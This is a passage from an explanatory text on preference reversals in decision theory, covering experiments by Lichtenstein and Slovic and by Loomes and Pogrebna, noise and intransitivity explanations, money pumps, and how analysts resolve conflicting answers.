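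Many chose the safer bet but gave the long shot the higher price. Few did the opposite.

| Experiment | People | Price they named | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | lowest selling price, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | highest buying price, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | lowest selling price, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

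In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were as high for reversals as for consistent answers, so they weren't choosing at random between bets they found equal.

The effect of wealth on buying and selling prices can't explain the pattern. It can make a consistent person's buying prices rank two bets differently from their choices, but it can't do this to their selling prices. Reversals were more common with selling prices.

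In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave people a reason to name their true price. After someone named a selling price, a roulette wheel determined a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the person sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise, they played the bet. A person who priced the bet too high could miss a good offer, and one who priced it too low could sell it for less than it was worth to them. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to make the reversals disappear, or at least become much rarer, but their own experiment still produced them.

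Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it too little to allow for the chance of losing. This error hardly affects the price of a bet that almost always pays $4, but it inflates the price of one that pays $16 a third of the time. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. One man defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

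### Noise that looks like a pattern

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random mistakes could explain the reversals. Suppose a proportion p of the answers come from a true preference for the safer bet, and people sometimes make mistakes when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Let a be the proportion of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet, d the proportion in which both favour the long shot, and b and c the proportions of the two kinds of reversal. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely for both bets, then

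p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The right side was about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. No value of p fits, so mistakes of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

But a different kind of noise can produce a lopsided pattern. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) imagine 100 people who choose a long shot over a safer bet half the time, and choose each bet over the same sum of money half the time. Their choices vary more when the long shot is involved, so if the sum is raised a little, they still choose the long shot over it 27% of the time, but the safer bet only 7% of the time.

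Now ask each person to make all three choices once. The chance that they choose the long shot over the money, the money over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot is

0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.126.

The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73 ≈ 0.026. So about 13 of the 100 people would seem to have one kind of cyclic preference and about 3 the other, although all of them have the same underlying transitive preferences.

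To allow for this sort of noise, Loomes and Pogrebna repeated their questions. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a 30% chance of £40 and each of nine sums from £4 to £12, four times per sum. They did the same for a 70% chance of £15, and also chose between the two bets eight times. For someone who chose a bet over money in 16 of 36 comparisons, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the bet's certainty equivalent as £3.50 + 16 × £0.25 = £7.50. This is roughly the sum at which the person would choose the bet half the time.

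With certainty equivalents estimated this way, only 10 of the 101 people chose the bet they valued less in most of their direct choices between the two. Nine of these ten reversals were of the usual kind, but none involved a difference in value of more than £1.50.

### The same people, asked directly

The second experiment, with 184 people, used a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. People made repeated choices and also stated the value of each bet four times by moving a slider. The payment rule, which worked much like the one with the roulette wheel, gave them a reason to be truthful.

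| Bet | Average value implied by choices | Average value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |

The values implied by choices produced 13 reversals, 12 of them of the usual kind, while the stated values produced 118, 117 of them of the usual kind. Noise can't account for the difference, because Loomes and Pogrebna used the median of each person's four stated values, which should have removed most of it. Most strikingly, 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

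On average, people gave the long shot two certainty equivalents almost £12 apart. They can't really have been indifferent between the long shot and both sums. Someone who thinks a bet is exactly as good as £18 should always take it over £11, but people took the long shot over £11 only about 15% of the time.

But the stated values were not random. People who gave one long shot a high value also tended to give another a high value, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 would mean identical orders). The correlation between a person's stated value for the long shot and the value implied by their choices was only 0.165. People seem to answer each type of question consistently but use a different method for each. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set of answers the true preferences.

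In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reexamined earlier experiments and concluded that when people have a monetary reason to tell the truth, a model of stable preferences with random error fits the results as well as any model could. That is hard to reconcile with the 117 reversals, which occurred under such incentives and persisted after errors were averaged out.

### How much is due to intransitive choice

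A person with intransitive preferences could produce a reversal without making a mistake. Suppose they prefer the long shot to £10, £10 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. They will price the long shot above £10 and the safer bet below £10, but still choose the safer bet. Regret theory, which gives extra weight to large differences between what a person gets and what they could have had, allows such preferences.

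Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, found systematic cycles in an experiment that asked only for choices. Only a minority of the answers formed cycles, and critics replied that noise could have produced the pattern. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that intransitivity couldn't adequately explain preference reversals, and that the main cause was the overpricing of long shots. In their experiment, payments depended only on which bet a person priced higher, so people had little reason to get the amounts right.

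Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments don't have that weakness and support much the same conclusion. Between 7% and 10% of their participants made choices that conflicted with transitivity even after repetition. These participants are the most likely victims of a money pump, but the trader would earn little from each. Most of the others would choose consistently if the trader offered them swaps instead of asking them for prices.

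### Trading against people who reverse

The money pump for preference reversals, described earlier, costs people the difference between their own prices for the two bets. Someone who preferred the safer bet and whose stated values matched the averages in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment would lose £9.45 a round (£18.32 − £8.87). But each round they would have to pay £18.32 for a long shot they would probably turn down in favour of £11.

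In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) avoided this problem by making the trades compulsory. Anyone whose prices and choices conflicted had to go through the cycle and lose money. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that, in this and later experiments, people who lost money each time they reversed quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also avoided reversals with new pairs of bets.

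The economists Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found in 2003 that people also applied the lesson to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no one could lose money. People mainly lowered their prices for long shots and kept their choices the same. This suggests they came to see the price as the mistake, which fits the evidence that long shots are overpriced. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found that explaining the pump with hypothetical examples had similar effects, so people didn't need to lose real money to change their answers.

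Compulsory trades show how much someone would lose if a trader could hold them to their answers, but not whether they would accept each swap. So none of this shows that people would enter a money pump voluntarily. Loomes and colleagues add that, outside the laboratory, people rarely meet obvious money pumps except in confidence tricks, and probably avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring strangers at the door, rather than by having consistent preferences.

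People may learn less from ordinary markets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people name selling prices in an auction repeated five times, and by the end the prices were generally consistent with their choices. But in such an auction, the person who asks for the least sells at the second-lowest asking price, and people tend to move their own price towards the last market price. Since the second-lowest price is usually below most asking prices, prices fall. They can fall furthest for long shots, whose value people are least sure of, so reversals could become rarer even if nobody noticed an inconsistency. In repeated markets run by Loomes and colleagues, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but reversals did not decrease.

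### People who aren't sure

The drift towards market prices suggests that some people have no exact equivalent to report. Mosteller and Nogee's repeated offers, described in the first section, gave early evidence of this. In one series, the bet had a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and otherwise paid a prize that varied. One man never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, he sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize rose.

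Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith suggested in 1986 that such uncertainty could itself explain reversals. Someone unsure what a 25% chance of £50 is worth can name any sum up to £50 without being obviously wrong, but only up to £12 for an 80% chance of £12. They therefore have much more room to overprice the less likely bet.

Their idea also predicts how people will state indifference probabilities. Suppose an experimenter asks what chance of £60 is exactly as good as a 70% chance of £15. A sensible answer can be as high as 70%, but for a 30% chance of £40 it can be no higher than 30%. Here the safer bet leaves more room for a high answer, so people should tend to reverse in the opposite direction, choosing the long shot but giving the safer bet the higher probability.

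David Butler and Graham Loomes tested these ideas in 2007 and, as Loomes and Pogrebna report, found some evidence that people's uncertainty about their own preferences varied as MacCrimmon and Smith had suggested. Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment is consistent with this. When people valued the same bet four times, their answers typically had a standard deviation of £2.89 for the long shot and 58p for the safer bet. Of the 184 people, 16 gave the same value every time for both bets.

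A person's answers can vary whether or not they have a preferential gap. Someone with one exact equivalent might miss it by a different amount each time, while someone with a threshold, or with several utility functions that disagree, might pick different numbers from an acceptable range. But a person who missed an exact equivalent should want to correct the answer on seeing it again. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, people made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Reversals of the usual kind still made up almost a third of the final answers.

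So a gap in preferences may be part of the explanation. Someone who can't rank the long shot against any sum between £6 and £18 could name £18 as its equivalent and later accept £11 instead of it without going against a preference. But a gap doesn't explain why people keep naming sums near the top of the range and making choices that fit the bottom, so the effect of the question is still needed to explain that pattern.

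### What analysts do with conflicting answers

If a person gives both 50% and 60% for the trip, an analyst can show them the swaps that the two answers would permit and ask which answer they want to change. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something similar with 11 of the 14 people in their third experiment. After the interviewer explained that their answers were inconsistent, six people changed at least one answer with a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the interviewer explained the money pump. The other two refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt about the bets.

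Eleven people are too few to support a general claim, and the interviewer pressed harder the longer someone resisted, so some may have given in to be polite. One man was content to price bets by one method and choose between them by another, and thought both were "sound enough" for betting. Lichtenstein and Slovic have some sympathy for this view. A rough method saves effort and may do nearly as well as a careful one, as long as nobody sets out to exploit it.

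Analysts can also try to prevent the conflict by changing the question. *Lottery Equivalents*, a 1986 paper, recommends comparing lotteries with lotteries, because people seem to give extra weight to a sure thing. Instead of asking what chance of $1,000 is as good as the trip, the analyst asks what chance is as good as a 50% chance of the trip. If the person says 27.5%, the analyst doubles it to get an indifference probability of 55%. The doubling relies on independence, so the result could be wrong for someone who rejects that principle.

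Analysts could also use Loomes and Pogrebna's repeated choices, but few people would answer 36 questions about every bet. A list of choices with steadily rising sums is faster, since the analyst only needs to see where the person switches from the bet to the money. But the switching point can depend on the sums on the list and their order. Analysts can hide the purpose of the questions by mixing in unrelated ones, which reduced reversals in an experiment with only 21 people. A survey of a large group can avoid these problems by asking each person to choose once between the bet and a randomly selected sum. This estimates a typical value for the group but not any individual's equivalent.

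Sometimes the analyst can leave the conflict unresolved. Wright, the congressman from the first section, should drop the clause from his bill if the weakened bill has a utility above 1/3. If he wavers between 0.5 and 0.6 for that utility, he should drop the clause either way. But suppose someone is choosing between the trip and a ticket that gives a 55% chance of $1,000. They should take the ticket if their indifference probability is 50% and keep the trip if it is 60%, so they have to decide which answer to give up.
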